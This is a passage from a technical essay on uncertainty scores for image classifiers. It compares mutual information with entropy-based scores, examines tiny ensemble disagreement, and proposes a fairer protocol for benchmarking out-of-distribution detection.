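The second factor is the total uncertainty under squared error, which depends only on the mean prediction and which an ordinary network can also compute. If σ² is nearly the same for every image, mutual information ranks the images exactly as this factor does. If σ² varies, the factor can still affect the ranking more than σ² does, as an example with three images and two possible classes shows.

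| Image | Mean prediction | Logit variance σ² | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Familiar and ambiguous | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.01 | 0.673 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar, but confidently classified | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.001 |

The unfamiliar image has ten times the logit variance of the ambiguous one but less than half the mutual information, so the two measures rank the images in opposite order. The softmax is nearly flat when one class has almost all the probability, so even large changes in the logits barely change the prediction. Overconfident predictions therefore lower the mutual information, which is supposed to reveal overconfidence.

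This approximation applies to the benchmark's SNGP and GP models, and it may explain why disagreement did worse than average entropy for GP. If σ² is only weakly related to whether an image is corrupted, multiplying by it only adds noise to a score that depends on the mean prediction. The approximation is poor for deep ensembles, whose members can differ by much more. But their probabilities also come from a softmax, which limits how far confident members can differ when they favour the same class.

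### Ranking with very small disagreement

The methods that use a single backbone produce little disagreement on familiar images. When Mucsányi and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10, the mean mutual information rounded to 0.000 for both SNGP and the shallow ensemble. The expected divergence from the central prediction, which is close to mutual information when predictions differ little, better indicates how small the disagreement was.

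| Method | 10% of the data | 50% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.258 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| SNGP | 0.0164 | 0.0011 | 0.0004 |
| PostNet | 0.0085 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Shallow ensemble | 0.0008 | 0.000002 | 0.0000016 |

(The paper prints these values under the heading "aleatoric". The columns headed "epistemic" repeat the average entropies, so the two headings appear to be swapped.)

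The shallow ensemble's disagreement fell about 400-fold between 10% and 50% of the data, then barely changed when the data doubled. A good measure of what a model doesn't know would be unlikely to follow this pattern. If each model made the same number of passes through its data, the larger sets also meant more training steps, which give weight decay more time to shrink the differences between heads. SWAG's mean mutual information rose from 0.285 to 0.348 as the training set grew, then dropped to 0.033.

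Very small values can still rank images well, because the AUROC depends only on their order. If every familiar image scored 0.000001 and every unfamiliar one 0.000003, the AUROC would be 1. Random sampling need not change the order, because with SNGP's 1,000 samples and two classes, the random error in the estimated variance is about 4% of the variance, however small the variance is.

Rounding is a bigger concern for the shallow ensemble. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, stores numbers just below 1 in steps of about 0.00000006. The average disagreement is 0.0000016, so many clear images probably have disagreements close to one step, and rounding may partly determine their order.

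Under the approximation for SNGP, mutual information can separate familiar from unfamiliar images even when its values are tiny and σ² is the same for every image, because the mean prediction is less confident on the unfamiliar ones. The entropy of an ordinary network's prediction would use the same information. To show that the spread adds information, an experimenter has to compare mutual information with a score computed from the same model's mean prediction.

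### Where disagreement does better

Disagreement has worked better in some other studies. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested it on medical image segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. The study used CT scans of lung nodules, MRI scans of tumours and photographs of the retina, each labelled by four or five experts. The unfamiliar images were artificially degraded scans or retinal photographs from other cameras.

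One study combined four ways of modelling ambiguity with several ways of modelling epistemic uncertainty, giving 19 valid combinations. For each, it tested whether the score that theory recommends for a task beat the alternative. The recommended scores were mutual information for OOD detection, average entropy for predicting annotator disagreement, and the entropy of the mean for calibration. The study summarised each comparison by the ratio of the two results, converted to a scale from −1 to 1 where positive values favour the recommended score. For example, if the recommended score achieves a result of 0.8 and the alternative 0.7, the value is about 0.08.

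The recommended score performed best for most combinations and tasks. Ensembles of five separately trained networks did best, both on this scale and on the tasks. For other models, OOD detection also depended on how they modelled ambiguity, which should not happen if mutual information isolates epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues also observed what they call epistemic collapse, where the model's predictions become so similar that mutual information is far smaller than average entropy. The entropy of the mean then almost equals average entropy, so these two scores can no longer serve different purposes. The CIFAR-10 averages for SNGP and the shallow ensemble show the same pattern.

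These results seem to conflict with the ImageNet ones. The amount of training data is a more likely reason than the kind of unfamiliar image, which cannot be the whole reason because both studies used noise and blur. The medical networks trained on 648 to 9,355 images, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million, so their members could differ more. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that their main results concern models trained on a large dataset and that models trained on little data may behave differently. Nobody has tested whether the amount of data explains the conflict by varying it while comparing estimators on OOD detection.

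Even if it is correct, it matters little for shallow ensembles. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, the shallow ensemble's expected divergence from the central prediction was already about 300 times smaller than the deep ensemble's.

### Matching the score to the task

Scoring rules let one choose an estimator without trying them all. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) considers a classifier that refuses to label its most uncertain images and is judged by its average loss on the rest. However many images it refuses, its average loss is lowest if it keeps those with the lowest expected loss. The best uncertainty score for ranking the images is therefore the expected loss, which is the total uncertainty derived from the same loss.

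Suppose the classifier has to refuse one of two images, with the earlier mean predictions of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and that these probabilities are correct. It should refuse the first image if the user counts errors, and the second if the user measures cross-entropy. If it refuses the image with the higher entropy, it refuses the second in both cases, which leaves a user who counts errors with an expected accuracy of 50% instead of 60%. The same estimator can therefore score well or badly on the same model and images, depending on the loss. This fits the probly benchmark, where replacing entropy with maximum probability removed most of the shallow ensemble's deficit at refusal on ImageNet.

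The argument assumes that the predicted probabilities are correct. If a network is overconfident on some kinds of image, its estimated losses are wrong and another score may rank the images better. An ordinary network can also compute the score that the argument supports, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a distributional method for refusal unless that method improves the mean prediction.

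Hofman and colleagues chose the score for two other tasks by experiment. In active learning, the epistemic score derived from zero-one loss consistently beat the alternatives. That score is positive only if some predictions favour a different class from the mean prediction, so it selects images where a new label could change the decision. For OOD detection, mutual information did best. This agrees with the medical study but not with the 2024 benchmark or with Wang and colleagues, who found the Wasserstein distance better on every OOD set. Mutual information may be the best of the scores derived from common losses but still perform worse than other scores.

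### The best of fourteen scores

Mucsányi and colleagues used the best of up to fourteen scores for each distributional method so that a poor default would not put it at a disadvantage, but they used only one standard score each for the baseline and most other deterministic methods.

The best of several noisy results is too high on average, even if the candidates are equally good. Suppose every score has a true AUROC of 0.700, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. The table shows the average measured AUROC of the best score.

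| Number of scores | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 0.706 | 0.702 |
| 11 | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| 14 | 0.709 | 0.703 |

If the errors in the scores were independent, a method judged by the best of its fourteen scores would appear to beat an equally good baseline with one score by 0.009 on average, and would come out ahead in 14 of 15 experiments. This inflation would matter because most methods in the benchmark were within 0.014 of the baseline at predicting errors on ImageNet.

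The real inflation was probably smaller, because the scores are highly correlated, so their errors are too, and averaging over five runs reduces those errors. The shallow ensemble's drop to the baseline's level is also unlikely to be due to chance, because mutual information can be a worse score for that model.

A larger problem is that the baseline may have had a better score available. In the 2022 experiments of Liu and colleagues, with networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, comparing SNGP's Dempster–Shafer score with the baseline's maximum probability would give SNGP a lead of 0.095 in AUROC. That is almost twice the lead of 0.053 when both models use the Dempster–Shafer score. Of that 0.053, 0.047 is already present when both models use maximum probability, and only 0.006 comes from SNGP benefiting more from the change of score.

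### A fairer protocol

An experiment could separate the two effects as follows:

1. Fix the list of candidate scores before testing. For the baseline, include entropy, maximum probability and the Dempster–Shafer score, each with and without temperature scaling.
2. Give every method the same budget for tuning its training settings.
3. Choose one score per method and task on validation images, averaged over several runs.
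4. Evaluate the chosen scores once, on separate test images.
5. Also report every method under one shared score, such as the maximum probability of the mean prediction.

The results under the shared score show how much the method improves the prediction itself, and any further lead under the chosen scores comes from the method's additional estimators.

OOD detection needs extra care in the third step. If the validation and test images have the same kind of corruption, the score is chosen using knowledge that a developer would not have in practice. The validation set should therefore contain corruptions or new classes that differ from those in the test set. Even then, the score that does best on the validation set may not do best on the test set. For instance, the dropout scores performed equally well under mild corruption, so a validation set with only mild corruption would not show that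 disagreement does worse than the other scores when corruption is stronger.

Smith and Ferrie's *U-SEG* (2026) comes closer to this protocol than the 2024 benchmark does. They studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using real and simulated images. To get several predictions from one network, they used Monte Carlo dropout, flipped or rescaled copies of the image, and earlier frames of the same video. This gave 39 configurations, including the baseline.

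They had eleven uncertainty measures, but the baseline could use only six, so they compared each method's best result with the baseline's best result. They argue that requiring average entropy for every method would exclude the baseline, while allowing only measures the baseline can compute would put the other methods at a disadvantage. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, choosing from eleven scores instead of six inflates the AUROC by only 0.002, compared with 0.009 for choosing from fourteen instead of one. But they had no held-out dataset, so they could not choose the measures on separate images.

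When both sides were optimised, the outcome depended on the task. The baseline was hard to beat at identifying badly labelled images when the network also had to separate individual objects, such as two cars parked side by side. Several sampling methods improved OOD detection by more than 10%. No measure was best overall, although mutual information was clearly the best for OOD detection.

That last result may be partly due to the video frames, which two thirds of the configurations used. The OOD images were street scenes with an unknown object added, and the earlier frames did not contain the object. Predictions from the different frames would therefore differ wherever the object appeared, even if the network could not recognise the object as unfamiliar. Smith and Ferrie call the exceptional results with video frames partly an artifact of this set-up. Shallow ensembles, SNGP and PostNet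 use only the image itself, so they could not benefit from this difference between frames.
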